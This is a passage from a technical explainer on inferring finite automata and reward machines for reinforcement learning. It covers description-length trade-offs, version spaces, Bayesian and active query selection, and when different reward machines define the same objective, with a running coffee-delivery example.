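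Codes can also differ in how many bits they use for large automata. *Succinct Representation for (Non)Deterministic Finite Automata* (2019) gives the minimum for encoding an arbitrary DFA with n states and σ events as (σ − 1) n log₂ n bits, plus a term proportional to n. A plain list of transition targets takes about σ n log₂ n bits. The list is longer because it uses about n log₂ n bits to record the numbering of the states, which can change without changing the automaton. With two events and large n, the list is roughly twice as long as necessary.

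Size is harder to compare when a task has several parts. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns a set of DFAs that must all accept a trace. Two three-state DFAs may fit the same sample as a two-state DFA paired with a four-state one, and neither pair is smaller in every respect. The algorithm therefore returns every combination of sizes that no other solution beats. In one example, the agent must respect two separate orderings of events. Two small DFAs describe this task, but a single DFA needs nine states. A search for the smallest single DFA is thus biased against tasks with independent parts.

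### Trading errors against size

If labels may be wrong, the learner can describe the sample with an automaton and a list of exceptions, and minimise their total length. Suppose all but one of 100 episodes fit the coffee task, and in the exception oco fails. The 1-limit task, which forbids any office visit before the first coffee, explains that failure but needs a fourth state.

Under the code in the table, with one more bit per state to mark it as accepting or not, the coffee machine takes 11.3 bits and the 1-limit machine takes 19. Identifying one exception among 100 traces takes 6.6 bits. The coffee machine with its exception comes to about 18 bits and wins. If oco fails in two of the 100 episodes, the exceptions take 12.3 bits and the 1-limit machine wins. (These figures leave out the few bits needed to state the numbers of states, transitions and exceptions, and a different code could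 move the switch by an episode or so.)

The reward-machine learner of Parac and colleagues uses a similar score, the length of the hypothesis plus a penalty for each example it fails to fit. If the penalty is infinite, the hypothesis must fit that example. In their illustration, a rule of length 2 fits both examples and scores 2. The learner prefers the empty hypothesis, which has a lower score of 1 because it misses one example with a penalty of 1. The user can adjust the balance between length and fit by raising the total of the penalties or changing how the program measures length.

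A rare trace poses a problem for such scores because it may be a sensor error or the only evidence of a real rule. Parac and colleagues weight each class of trace (success, failure or unfinished) in inverse proportion to its frequency. They also add traces generated from the current machine, so that the learner retains valid behaviour that the agent no longer shows.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues apply the same trade-off to unlabelled demonstrations. In their example, an agent on a windy grid slips into water, detours to a drying square and then continues. If its task were only to avoid lava and reach a recharging square, the detour would be surprising. A task that also requires drying off after water has a longer code but makes the demonstration much more probable. Their program, DISS, looks for a task that minimises the sum of its code length and the surprise of the demonstrations, defined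 as the negative logarithm of their probability.

On this grid, the choice of code affected which task DISS found. When it used single DFAs, it returned one that permitted a sequence of squares the task forbids. Lauffer and colleagues then used sets of DFAs, measuring each set by the combined length of its DFAs' codes, and recovered the demonstrated task exactly.

### One rule that breaks the coffee tie

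A learner can restrict the structure of the machine instead of using a preference. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) calls a reward machine non-stuttering if an event that leads into a state never leads out of it. In symbols, if δ(u, a) = u′, then δ(u′, a) = u′. The paper's example is a patrol through rooms A, B, C and D in order, where spending three steps in room A has the same effect as spending one.

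The rule removes five of the six coffee candidates:

- Event c leads from state 0 to state 1, so c must lead from state 1 back to itself. This removes the four machines in which a second coffee leads to state 0 or state 2.
- Event o leads from state 1 to state 2, so o cannot also lead into state 1. It must therefore leave state 0 unchanged, which removes "the office at any event except the first".

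Only the true task remains, although the sample contains neither oo nor cc. The rule supplies both of the missing verdicts.

In this example, the rule can replace the limit on the number of states. A non-stuttering machine treats consecutive repeats of an event as one, so its verdict on a trace depends only on the trace with repeats removed. With only c and o, such traces alternate between the two. The episode co settles every trace that starts with c, because it ends in success. The episode oco does the same for traces that start with o, provided the learner sees the verdict after every step. These two episodes therefore identify the coffee task among non-stuttering machines of any size. They rule out the 1-limit task, which also obeys the rule, and "both places in either order", which would already succeed at oc.

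### When repetition matters

The rule is false for any task in which repeating an event changes what the agent still has to do. "Enter the office twice" needs one o to lead into a state and the next o to lead out of it. If the sample contains the failure o and the success oo, no non-stuttering machine fits, so the learner can at least detect the problem. But if a second coffee cancels the first and the sample has only the original four traces, the rule selects the ordinary coffee task, and nothing in the sample contradicts it.

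Shehab and colleagues use the rule only when the designer already knows that the machine is non-stuttering. The rule lets the learner shorten its traces by deleting repeated events. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues do this in *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) and find much better machines with the same computing budget. They need the rule because the agent later runs the machine on traces that still contain repeats. Without the rule, a machine that fits the shortened traces could change state whenever the agent stayed where it was. They point out that if repeats carry information, the shortened traces may still help to find a good machine quickly but no longer lead to the best one.

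The rule's effect also depends on what counts as an event. The coffee traces omit steps on which neither event occurs, so cc means that the agent left the coffee square and came back. If leaving were its own event, a non-stuttering machine could count visits and still ignore the time spent on the square.

### Where the smallest machine falls short

Preferring smaller automata worked well on the random targets in the Abbadingo experiments, where running two versions of EDSM and keeping the smaller result was accurate more often than using either version alone. The samples were large relative to their targets, so a wrong automaton as large as the target was unlikely to fit by chance.

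Minimality has a different effect when the sample is small, because the smallest machine omits any rule that no episode has tested. In the full coffee task used by Parac and colleagues, entering a marked square is an unrecoverable failure, so the task's machine has a fourth state for failure. If the agent never enters a marked square during the recorded episodes, three states are enough to fit the sample. In every such three-state machine, c leads from state 0 to state 1 and o leads from state 1 to success. Success therefore remains possible from every state, so none of these machines can represent an unrecoverable failure, however the learner breaks ties among them.

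Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a case where the smallest machine assigns every reward correctly but is still a poor choice. Three rooms open onto a hallway, and pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. The agent can see only the room it is in.

Eating a cookie is an event, so a machine with one state can output the right rewards. But the agent can't use that single state to remember whether it has pressed the button or which room it has already checked. A three-state machine is enough for optimal behaviour, with one state for going to the button, one for checking the blue room and one for going to the green room. A four-state machine records everything useful about the cookie, with one state each for no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room and a cookie in the blue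 room. All three machines define the same reward, so no reward data can distinguish them.

The smallest machine represents the objective correctly here, but it does not keep track of what the agent has seen. The agent needs that memory because its current observation does not reveal everything it needs to know about its surroundings. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore choose the machine that best predicts the agent's next observation. For each machine state and current observation, their method counts the different observations that followed in the data, then minimises the sum of the logarithms of these counts over all steps. If the agent has found the blue room empty after pressing the button, the four-state machine leaves only one possibility for the green room, while the one-state machine leaves two. Splitting a state can never increase the counts, so the method also needs a preset limit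 on the number of states.

Wu and colleagues keep the minimality criterion but apply it separately to their reward machine and their transition machine. In their example, the agent must visit a toilet behind a locked door before it sits on a sofa. The smallest reward machine has two states, which record only whether the agent has visited the toilet. The transition machine must record whether the agent has the key. Each machine then needs only enough states for its own predictions.

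## Can a learner keep every consistent automaton instead of choosing one?

A learner can keep the whole version space, which is the set of all automata in a chosen class that are consistent with the sample. A tie-breaking rule keeps only one of them and may discard the true one. A learner that keeps the whole set gives a definite verdict on a trace only if every automaton in it agrees.

After the first four coffee traces, the version space among three-state machines consists of the six machines compared earlier. They all accept co, so an agent that sticks to co succeeds whichever machine is right. They disagree about oo, cc and cco, so the learner can rule some of them out by trying those episodes.

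### A lattice of merged trees

Six machines can be listed, but larger version spaces need a more compact description. *What is the search space of Regular Inference?* (Dupont, Miclet and Vidal, 1994) describes one that starts from the prefix tree of the successes alone. Every way of sorting the tree's states into groups gives an automaton with one state per group. Merging groups never removes a trace from the language. The automata therefore form a lattice, an order in which any two have a closest common generalisation and a closest common specialisation. The tree is at one end, and a one-state automaton that accepts everything is at the other.

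The recorded failures rule out the automata that generalise too far. The border set contains the consistent automata that any further merge would make inconsistent. Any automaton between the tree and a member of the border set is also consistent, because it accepts all the successes and nothing that member rejects. The border set therefore describes the whole version space within the lattice.

Suppose the agent runs the single episode occo and sees the reward at every step. The tree has five states, for ε, o, oc, occ and occo, and there are 52 ways to group them. Only occo succeeds, so its state must stay alone. The state for ε cannot join the one for occ, because event o would then lead from the start to success. Ten groupings remain, and four of them form the border set:

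| Groups, besides occo on its own | Traces accepted |
|---|---|
| {ε, o}, {oc, occ} | any number of office visits, at least one coffee visit, then the office (the true task) |
| {ε, oc}, {o, occ} | those whose first office visit at an even-numbered event is the last event |
| {ε}, {o, oc, occ} | an office visit, any number of coffee visits, then the office |
| {ε, o, oc}, {occ} | any trace that ends with a coffee visit and then an office visit |

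The last automaton is nondeterministic, since c can lead from its first state either back to the same state or on to the next.

The true task's automaton may not be in the border set. If the task were "make exactly two coffee visits in a row, then enter the office", its automaton would keep oc and occ separate. Merging them contradicts no recorded failure, so this automaton is in the version space but not in the border set.

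### When the lattice contains the true task

Dupont and Miclet (1998), in *Inférence grammaticale régulière*, give a condition under which the target's smallest DFA is in the lattice. The successes must be structurally complete for that DFA, meaning that together they use all its transitions, and at least one ends in each accepting state. Transitions into a rejecting dead end do not count, because no success can use them. In the coffee task, the trace occo meets this condition by itself. It uses, in order, the loop for early office visits, the step to "has coffee", the loop for a second coffee and the final step to success.

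The trace co leaves at least one transition unused in each of the six machines, because it contains neither an early office visit nor a second coffee. None of the six is therefore in the lattice built from co. The tree for co has three states, which can be grouped in five ways, and the failures ε, c and o rule out every grouping except the tree itself. Structural completeness keeps the number of candidates finite, as a limit on the number of states does. It also has to be assumed, because a learner cannot check whether its successes have used every transition of an unknown automaton.

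The lattice grows very quickly, and Dupont and Miclet calculate that a tree with 30 states has about 8.5 × 10²³ groupings. A program can ignore the nondeterministic automata, because Dupont and Miclet prove that a sequence of ever coarser DFAs leads from the tree to each DFA in the lattice. A new failed trace only removes candidates, while a new successful one can add states to the tree and so enlarge the lattice. *Incremental Regular Inference* (Dupont, 1996) extended the description to traces that arrive one at a time.

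### Listing all the smallest automata

A learner can also restrict the version space to automata with the fewest states and list them with a satisfiability solver. In Ulyantsev and colleagues' method, the solver finds one smallest DFA, the program adds a constraint that forbids only that transition table, and these steps repeat until no solution remains. Their fixed numbering of the states prevents the same automaton from being listed again with its states numbered differently. Zakirzyanov, Shalyto and Ulyantsev (2018) returned to the problem in *Finding All Minimum-Size DFA Consistent with Given Examples*.

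The 2016 experiments used random automata over two events, with 100 samples for each setting. The table shows how many of the 100 samples had more than one smallest DFA:

| States | 5 traces per state | 10 per state | 25 per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 31 | 14 |
| 8 | 91 | 36 | 11 |
| 10 | 99 | 43 | 12 |
| 12 | 100 | 52 | 8 |

With few traces, almost every sample has a tie, and some samples still have one at 25 traces per state. The table shows how many samples had a tie, but not how many automata tied. For 12 states and 60 traces, listing the tied automata took 63 seconds on average with a solver that kept its earlier work and 2,051 seconds with one that restarted each time.

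These figures also understate the ambiguity, because the method turns any transition that no trace uses into a loop, to avoid listing automata that differ only in such transitions. None of the first four coffee traces contains a second coffee, so the method assumes that a second coffee leaves the state unchanged. It would list only two of the six machines, the true task and "the office at any event except the first", although the other four have the same number of states and fit the same traces.

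### Giving each automaton a probability

A list treats all its members alike. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability P(A) for each automaton A and updates it on the sample S:

P(A | S) is proportional to P(A) × P(S | A).

The posterior weight of an automaton A is proportional to its prior weight times its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed labels if A is the true task. If the labels are exact, the likelihood is 1 for a consistent automaton and 0 for any other, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the version space and rescaled to add up to 1. If each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, every label that contradicts an automaton divides its weight by nine, relative to an automaton that matches the label, without reducing it to zero.

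When there are too many automata to list, a program can draw samples from the posterior with a Markov chain. At each step, it proposes a small change to its current automaton, such as redirecting one transition. It accepts the change if the posterior weight does not fall, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old. In the long run, it visits each automaton in proportion to its weight, provided that the changes can reach them all. Redirecting one transition at a time is enough to connect the six coffee machines. In other samples, two consistent automata may differ in several transitions, with only inconsistent ones in between. The chain can never move from one to the other with exact labels, and rarely does so with a low noise rate.

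Other programs search for probable automata instead of sampling them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues minimise the task's code length plus the surprise of the demonstrations. This sum is the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood, so the task with the lowest score is the most probable. Their program DISS converts the problem of learning from unlabelled demonstrations into one of learning from labelled examples. It uses a planner to find a path whose label, if changed, would make the demonstrations less surprising under the current task. An identification algorithm then proposes DFAs that fit the new labels. This kind of search can find good candidates, but it does not measure the total probability of the tasks it missed.

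In the StaMinA competition, DFASAT took a vote among its automata, which is a rougher substitute for a posterior. The share of automata that accepted a trace depended on which ones the solver happened to find, so it was not the probability that the trace would succeed.

### Which coffee episode to try next

If each of the six coffee machines has a probability of 1/6, the traces oo, cc and cco succeed with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, because three machines accept oo, two accept cc and four accept cco.

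We can compare the traces as tests by how much each is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty, measured in bits. With six equally likely machines, that uncertainty is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Each machine determines the outcome of every trace, so the expected reduction from a trace is −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of its possible outcomes.

| Episode | What the agent observes | Probabilities of the outcomes | Expected gain |
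|---|---|---|---|
| oo | final verdict | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 bit |
| cc | final verdict | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.92 bits |
| cco | final verdict | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.92 bits |
| cco | reward at each step | 1/3 (success at cc), 1/3 (at cco), 1/3 (never) | 1.58 bits |

If the agent sees only one verdict per episode, oo is the best choice because it removes three machines whatever the verdict. With rewards at every step, cco is better. It shows whether a second coffee completes the task, changes nothing or cancels the first, and leaves two machines in each case. If cco fails, the agent can continue to ccoo, where the second office visit separates the last two machines. This raises the expected gain slightly, to 1.92 bits, the most possible from a single trace here.

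These numbers all depend on the prior. In the DFA encoding that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use, each extra listed transition divides the prior by 18. With this prior, the true task has a posterior probability of 85 per cent after the same four traces, and the probability that oo succeeds is about 5 per cent instead of 50. A learner would then expect to gain only 0.3 bits from testing oo and may decide that the test is not worth an episode.

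### Queries that split the candidates

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) use disagreement to choose data when the learner sees neither rewards nor events. The learner knows how an expert robot on a 4 by 4 grid chooses its actions after any path. From this it must infer both the reward machine and the event for each square. If the expert acts differently in the same square after two different paths, those paths must lead to different machine states. A satisfiability solver looks for the machines in which every such pair of paths leads to different states.

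Comparing all paths of up to |S| × u² steps is always enough, where |S| is the number of squares and u is the largest number of machine states allowed. The proof works by running the true and learned machines side by side and cutting out repeated situations. For 16 squares and four machine states, the bound is 256 steps. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so checking them all soon becomes infeasible.

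The active method starts with short paths and collects the machines that fit. It then generates pairs of paths that are one step longer and end in the same square, and tests each pair on a sample of those machines. For the best pairs, half the machines send both paths to the same state and half send them to different states. The learner queries the expert's behaviour on the 250 best pairs, adds any that show a difference, solves again and moves on to longer paths. If the expert acts differently after the two paths, the half that send both to the same state are wrong. If it acts the same, the learner cannot rule out any machines, because different machine states can produce the same behaviour.

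In one task, the robot patrols four rooms in order. After paths of up to six steps, 1,152 solutions remained. The correct answer accounts for 36 of them, which differ only in the names of states and events. With 200 machines in the sample, the active method had narrowed the set to these 36 in 96.6 per cent of 30 trials by the time paths reached 13 steps. Random queries still left 378 solutions on average. The savings over checking every path were substantial:

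| Method | Longest path | Pairs stored | Memory for the pairs | Mean total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every path | 9 steps | 414 million | 24.76 GB | 7,186 s |
| Active queries | 13 steps | 0.292 million | 0.147 GB | 3,545 s |

Time fell less than memory because the active method's first solve, which used all paths of up to six steps, took 2,350 seconds. A second task was to move goods between two points while avoiding a danger zone. Using a sample of 100 machines, the active method found the correct machine by 12 steps in all 15 trials. Random queries had ruled out very little even at 20 steps.

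Shehab and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a finite set of states and access to the expert's exact policy. It also continues until all the remaining machines are identical apart from renaming, although it could stop earlier if they all led to the same optimal behaviour.

A reinforcement-learning agent has to run the tests that distinguish candidate automata itself, and it may have little reason to do so. Parac and colleagues note that a policy that exploits the agent's current automaton can end up collecting only successes along a single path, with no dead ends or unfinished attempts. The agent then can't distinguish candidates that differ only on other traces, however many episodes it runs.

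A description of the task in words can sometimes replace a test. *L\*LM* (2024) presents an algorithm that learns a DFA from labelled examples, demonstrations and a description. The algorithm asks a language model questions that it can answer with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The DFA always fits the labelled examples. In the experiments, adding a description made the DFA easier to learn, and letting the model answer "unsure" improved the results. For the coffee task, a description such as "bring coffee to the office" would probably settle the label of oo without running an episode.

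### When the true task is not among the candidates

If every test removed half the candidates, 80 tests would be enough to single out one of the 8.5 × 10²³ groupings of a 30-state tree. Finding tests that divide such a large set evenly is harder than running that many. A program can estimate from a sample of automata how a test would divide the set, as Shehab and colleagues do, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the sample.

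No choice of tests can identify the true task if it is outside the class. Suppose it is the 1-limit task, in which an office visit before the first coffee makes success impossible, and the learner considers only the six three-state machines. It runs oo and cco, observes the rewards at every step, and assigns probability 1 to the ordinary coffee task. With no other candidate left, the learner has no reason to try oco, the trace on which the ordinary coffee task wrongly predicts success. If the agent happens to run oco and it fails, the version space becomes empty, and the learner discovers that its class was too small. A learner that allows for wrong labels would not get even this warning, since it could treat the failure as noise.

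If the prior also covers larger machines, the learner remains uncertain about whether oco fails. Under the code used earlier to weigh exceptions against states, the 1-limit machine is about eight bits longer than the coffee machine. If only these two candidates remain, the learner still assigns a probability of about 1 in 200 to oco failing.

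## When do two different reward machines set the same objective?

A learner that keeps several candidate machines does not need to separate those that would lead the agent to behave in the same way. How many it can treat as the same depends on the notion of equivalence. Four notions are useful for reward machines, each looser than the one before:

1. The machines are identical apart from the names of their states.
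2. They output the same rewards for every trace. Identical machines do this, because renaming a state changes no reward.
3. They output the same rewards for every attainable trace, which is a trace that some behaviour can produce in the given environment. Machines that agree on all traces also agree on these.
4. They have the same optimal policies in the given environment. If two machines agree on every attainable trace, each policy earns the same expected return under both, so the same policies are best.

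Each implication holds in one direction only.

### Extra states and unattainable traces

In the coffee reward machine, event c leads from the waiting state back to itself. Suppose we split this state in two, with c leading from each to the other and o leading from both to success with a reward of 1. The new machine has four states rather than three but outputs the same rewards for every trace. Two machines that output the same rewards for every trace can differ only in such extra states. If each has as few states as its rewards allow, they are identical apart from the names of their states, just as the smallest DFA for a language is unique.

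Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to single states. Two states of different machines are equivalent if, starting from them, the machines output the same rewards for every trace. Equivalent states have the same optimal q-values, so JIRP can carry these values over when it replaces one hypothesis with another. Suppose its hypothesis rewards an office visit at any event except the first. The trace oo then contradicts this hypothesis, and JIRP switches to the coffee task. The two machines' waiting states, in which an office visit earns the reward, are equivalent. The agent can therefore keep what it has learned about delivering coffee and only has to relearn what to do before it has coffee.

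These two machines can also give the same rewards on every trace an agent can produce. This happens in a corridor of three squares, with the start at one end, the coffee square in the middle and the office at the other end. The agent must cross the coffee square to reach the office, so every attainable trace begins with c. After that first c, the machines are in equivalent states and output the same rewards. They differ on the trace oo, which no agent can produce in this corridor.

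The same thing happened in an experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which a simulated vehicle had to reach a destination while obeying right-of-way rules. At each intersection, it had to stop for exactly one time unit if it was on an ordinary road and keep moving if it was on a priority road. In a typical run, the last machine JIRP inferred differed from the true one, but the two agreed on every attainable trace.

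If both machines and the environment are known, a program can check this kind of agreement by running all three together. It visits every reachable combination of environment state, first machine state and second machine state, and compares the two machines' rewards for each possible next step. On the 12 by 9 coffee grid, two three-state machines give at most 108 × 3 × 3 = 972 combinations.

### Different rewards, same best behaviour

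Potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, changes the rewards without changing the optimal policies. For a reward machine, we can give every state u a number Φ(u), called its potential. A transition from u to u′ that used to pay r now pays

r + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u),

where γ is the discount factor. For the coffee task, let γ be 0.9, and let the waiting state have a potential of 0.5 and the other two states a potential of 0:

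| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet, stays there | 0 | 0 |
| Gets coffee | 0 | 0.45 |
| Keeps waiting | 0 | −0.05 |
| Delivers coffee | 1 | 0.5 |

The machine must now read every step, including those on which neither event occurs, because waiting earns a negative reward. On the four-step walk from the first section, the agent gets coffee on the first step and delivers it on the fourth. The discounted return is 0.9³ = 0.729 under the original machine and 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.81 × 0.05 + 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.729 under the shaped machine.

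The totals match because the potential added at one step cancels the potential subtracted at the next. Over T steps, only γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀) remains, where u₀ is the first machine state and u_T the last. The second term is the same for every policy. The first shrinks to zero if the run continues forever, and is zero if the episode ends in a state with potential 0. A time limit can break this condition. If it stops the episode while the agent is waiting with its coffee, the agent keeps a small bonus for an unfinished task. The designer can prevent this by treating the potential as zero whenever an episode ends.

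Noisy rewards can also differ without changing the optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* calls two machines equivalent in expectation if, for every trace, they have the same expected reward at each step. It proves that such machines have the same optimal policy in the same environment. A fixed reward of 1 for a delivery is therefore interchangeable with a random reward between 0.8 and 1.2 with an average of 1. This simplifies inference, because the learner only needs to get the average rewards right.

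All of this assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment. In the cookie task described earlier, machines with one, three and four states output the same rewards, but an agent that sees only its current room needs the extra states as memory.

### Comparing machines by behaviour alone

Sometimes a learner can observe how an expert acts but sees neither the rewards nor the machine's states. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, a newer edition of the paper with the non-stuttering rule, work out what such a learner can recover. The expert follows a policy over pairs of environment state and machine state. Since the learner cannot see the machine state, they replace it with the history of events that led to it. The result is the prefix tree policy,

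π(a | s, σ) = π_expert(a | s, δ\*(u₀, σ)),

where σ is an attainable history that can end in environment state s, and δ\*(u₀, σ) is the machine state that σ leads to. On the coffee grid, an expert standing on (4, 6) tends to go left to the coffee square if its history contains no c, and down towards the office if it does.

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies give the same prefix tree policy. Machines that output the same rewards for every trace are policy-equivalent. For machines with a single state, policy equivalence reduces to the usual notion of equivalence in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of inferring rewards from behaviour.

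The expert maximises the discounted sum of its rewards plus a bonus for the randomness (entropy) of its choices. This objective has a unique optimal policy, which gives every action some probability and gives higher probability to better actions. Policy equivalence is therefore stricter than having the same best behaviour in the ordinary sense. Doubling all the rewards in the coffee task would not change the best route, but this expert would follow it more consistently, so the original and doubled machines are not policy-equivalent. Shaping does preserve policy equivalence, because it lowers the values of all actions in machine state u by the same amount, Φ(u), and the expert's probabilities depend only on the differences between those values.

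As in the active method described earlier, a satisfiability solver searches for a reward machine. If the expert acts differently after two histories that end in the same environment state, the machine must be in a different state after each. On the coffee grid, the expert acts differently at (4, 6) with coffee than without it, so the machine must be in different states after those two histories.

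The solver determines only the transitions. A final step uses inverse reinforcement learning to look for rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

### How long the histories must be

The limit on path length given earlier, |S| × u² for an environment with |S| states and a machine with at most u, also applies here. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories up to this length are enough to recover a policy-equivalent machine. The proof assumes the opposite and shortens the offending histories:

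1. Suppose that a learned machine separates every required pair up to that length but fails on a longer pair. The two histories end in the same environment state and the expert acts differently after them, yet the learned machine sends them to the same state.
2. Run the environment, the true machine and the learned machine together on each history. They can be in at most |S| × u × u combinations of states.
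3. A history with more events than this must visit some combination twice. Cut out everything between the two visits. The remaining steps are still possible, because they continue from the same environment state, and they end in the same combination as before. Repeat until the history has at most |S| × u² events.
4. Each shortened history leads the true machine to the same state as the original did, so the expert still acts differently after the two. The learned machine still sends both to one state. It therefore fails on a pair within the permitted length, which contradicts the first step.

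The bound is usually far larger than necessary. Experiments by Shehab and colleagues needed much shorter histories:

| Task | Environment states | Machine states allowed | Theorem's length | Length used | Pairs to separate | Machines found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 6 |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | the true one, up to renaming |
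| Stack blocks in three configurations | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 2 |
| Stack blocks, one configuration forbidden | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | 24,763 | over 1,000 |

In the patrol task, the initial state is fixed and the other three can be labeled in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so the six solutions are all the same machine with different state labels. Without the non-stuttering rule, the solver would have had to separate 168,341 pairs and would have taken 7 seconds instead of 0.8.

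Adding a hallway H between the rooms changes which traces are attainable. The shortest history that reaches the last stage of the patrol is now AHBHC instead of ABC. The learner therefore needs longer histories, although the task is the same and the environment has fewer states.

For larger environments, the theorem mainly guarantees that some finite history length is enough. Shehab and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm, whose positions and speeds they divided into about 17.4 million states. With three machine states, the theorem would require histories of about 157 million events, while the arm's episodes lasted 160 steps.

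The same proof works when the learner must also infer the event for each square, as in the 2026 paper by Shehab and colleagues, because the combinations of states do not include events. Policy equivalence then applies to a machine together with its labels, so more solutions count as the same. In the task of moving goods while avoiding a danger zone, histories of up to nine squares left 12 solutions that differ only in the names of states and events.

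### When success and failure look alike

The last task in the table is the only one for which the solver found many machines that differ in more than their state names. A robot has to stack three blocks in configuration a and then in configuration b without passing through configuration d. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through d, it receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four states: the start, the stage after a, success and failure.

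Whatever it does, the robot earns 1 after success and 0 after failure. Since its actions no longer affect its rewards, the entropy bonus makes its behaviour uniformly random in both cases. The learner therefore cannot distinguish the history a, b from the history a, d, b, although only the first is a success. No pair of histories can separate the two final states. With four states, the solver has one more than the behaviour requires and can use it in many ways, which leads to more than 1,000 solutions. Limited to three states, it finds a single machine, up to renaming, in which one final state covers both outcomes.

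Shaping shows how this smaller machine can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose that the step into success also earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from then on has a discounted total of 10. If the success state has a potential of 10 and all other states have a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for the step into success and 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 for each later step. The success and failure states then both give a reward of 0 for ever, so they can merge. The rewards for success and failure now differ only on the transitions into the merged state, so someone who looked only at the machine's current state could no longer tell whether the robot had succeeded.

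### A finite number of demonstrations

The theorem requires the expert's exact action probabilities after every history up to the given length. A learner normally has to estimate them from recorded behaviour, and chance alone will make some estimates differ. In the newer edition, Shehab and colleagues therefore count how often the expert chose each action and separate two histories only if the difference passes a statistical threshold. They also replace the satisfiability problem with a weighted version, which allows some constraints to be violated for a penalty, in case a few pairs of histories were separated wrongly.

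For the stacking task without a forbidden configuration, 1,000 demonstrations of 20 steps left 24 candidate machines. With 5,000 demonstrations, four remained, but these were only two different machines, each with two sets of names. In the wrong one, returning to the first configuration after reaching the second sent the robot back a stage. It took a million demonstrations to rule this machine out.

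When one configuration was forbidden, 1,000 demonstrations reduced the candidates to four, and a million reduced them no further. The four candidates again represented two different machines. In one of them, passing through the forbidden configuration after the first stage had no effect. This machine is not policy-equivalent to the true one, because the expert acts randomly after entering the forbidden configuration and purposefully if it has stayed out.

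The learner could rule it out only by comparing the expert's behaviour in the first configuration before and after a visit to the forbidden one. Demonstrations of 20 steps are long enough for the expert to make that visit and return. But an expert acting at random after its mistake may take many attempts to get back, so Shehab and colleagues suggest that collecting this evidence might require a much larger dataset.

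Real behaviour may not fit the model of an expert that maximises reward and entropy. From 200 recorded paths of water-restricted mice, the method found a unique two-state machine, but the inferred rewards reproduced the mice's choices poorly. The distance between the predicted and observed policies was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a uniformly random policy. Allowing a third state gave a distance of 2.71. A unique solution here means that only one machine of that size fits the constraints, and that machine can still describe the behaviour poorly.

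### Moving to another environment

Agreement on attainable traces and policy equivalence both depend on the environment. In the three-square corridor, the coffee machine and the machine that rewards an office visit at any event except the first lead to the same behaviour. On an open grid, the trace oo becomes attainable, and the two machines reward it differently.

A new environment can distinguish two machines even if it adds no new kind of trace, because it can change how long it takes to get from one event to another. For example, we can modify the coffee machine by adding a bonus of 0.5 for the first coffee, without the compensating penalties that shaping would include. If the environment has a single coffee square and moves always succeed, the original and modified machines have the same optimal behaviour, which is to go to the coffee square and then to the office, each as fast as possible.

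Now consider a straight corridor with one coffee square a single step to the left of the start, another four steps to the right, and the office eight steps to the right. With γ = 0.9, the discounted returns are:

| Route | Original machine | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Go right, delivering on step 8 | 0.478 | 0.843 |
| Go left first, delivering on step 10 | 0.387 | 0.887 |

Under the original machine, the agent should walk straight to the office and pick up coffee on the way. The bonus makes it worth stepping left first, although this delays delivery by two steps. A learner that knew only the behaviour of an ordinary reward-maximising agent in the first environment could not have told which machine was right.

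Potential-based shaping avoids this problem when the potentials depend only on the machine's states. The potentials then cancel along every route, so the shaped coffee machine assigns the two routes 0.478 and 0.387, as the original does. The shaped machine would no longer be safe to use if the new environment had a different discount factor, because its transition rewards were calculated for γ = 0.9.

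## What is missing from traces that the agent's own policy collects?

When an agent learns its reward machine and its policy together, it uses the current machine to choose its behaviour, records only the traces that behaviour produces, and infers the next machine from them. Suppose an agent on the coffee grid always steps onto the coffee square and then walks straight to the office. Every episode gives the trace co, with the rewards 0 and 1. The agent never records oo, cc or cco, so all six three-state machines still fit its traces even after a million episodes.

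The loop does correct some mistakes. JIRP, the algorithm by Xu and colleagues, infers a new smallest machine whenever an episode contradicts the old one. Suppose its first machine never gives a reward. The agent wanders until it happens to produce co. The smallest automaton that fits this episode has two states and rewards any office visit. The agent then walks straight to the office, gets nothing, and so adds the failure o to its sample. Now the six machines tie, and the agent's next discovery depends on which one the program returns. On the grid from the first section, the coffee square is one step from the start and the office is two:

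| Machine returned | Quickest way to its reward | What the agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| Office at any time after coffee (the true task) | co, in 4 steps | the expected reward |
| Office after an odd number of coffee visits | co, in 4 steps | the expected reward |
| Coffee, then either place | cc, in 3 steps | no reward, which refutes the machine |
| Any two places | cc, in 3 steps | no reward, which refutes the machine |
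| Office at any event except the first | co or oo, in 4 steps each | a contradiction only if it chooses oo |
| Office at an even-numbered event | co or oo, in 4 steps each | a contradiction only if it chooses oo |

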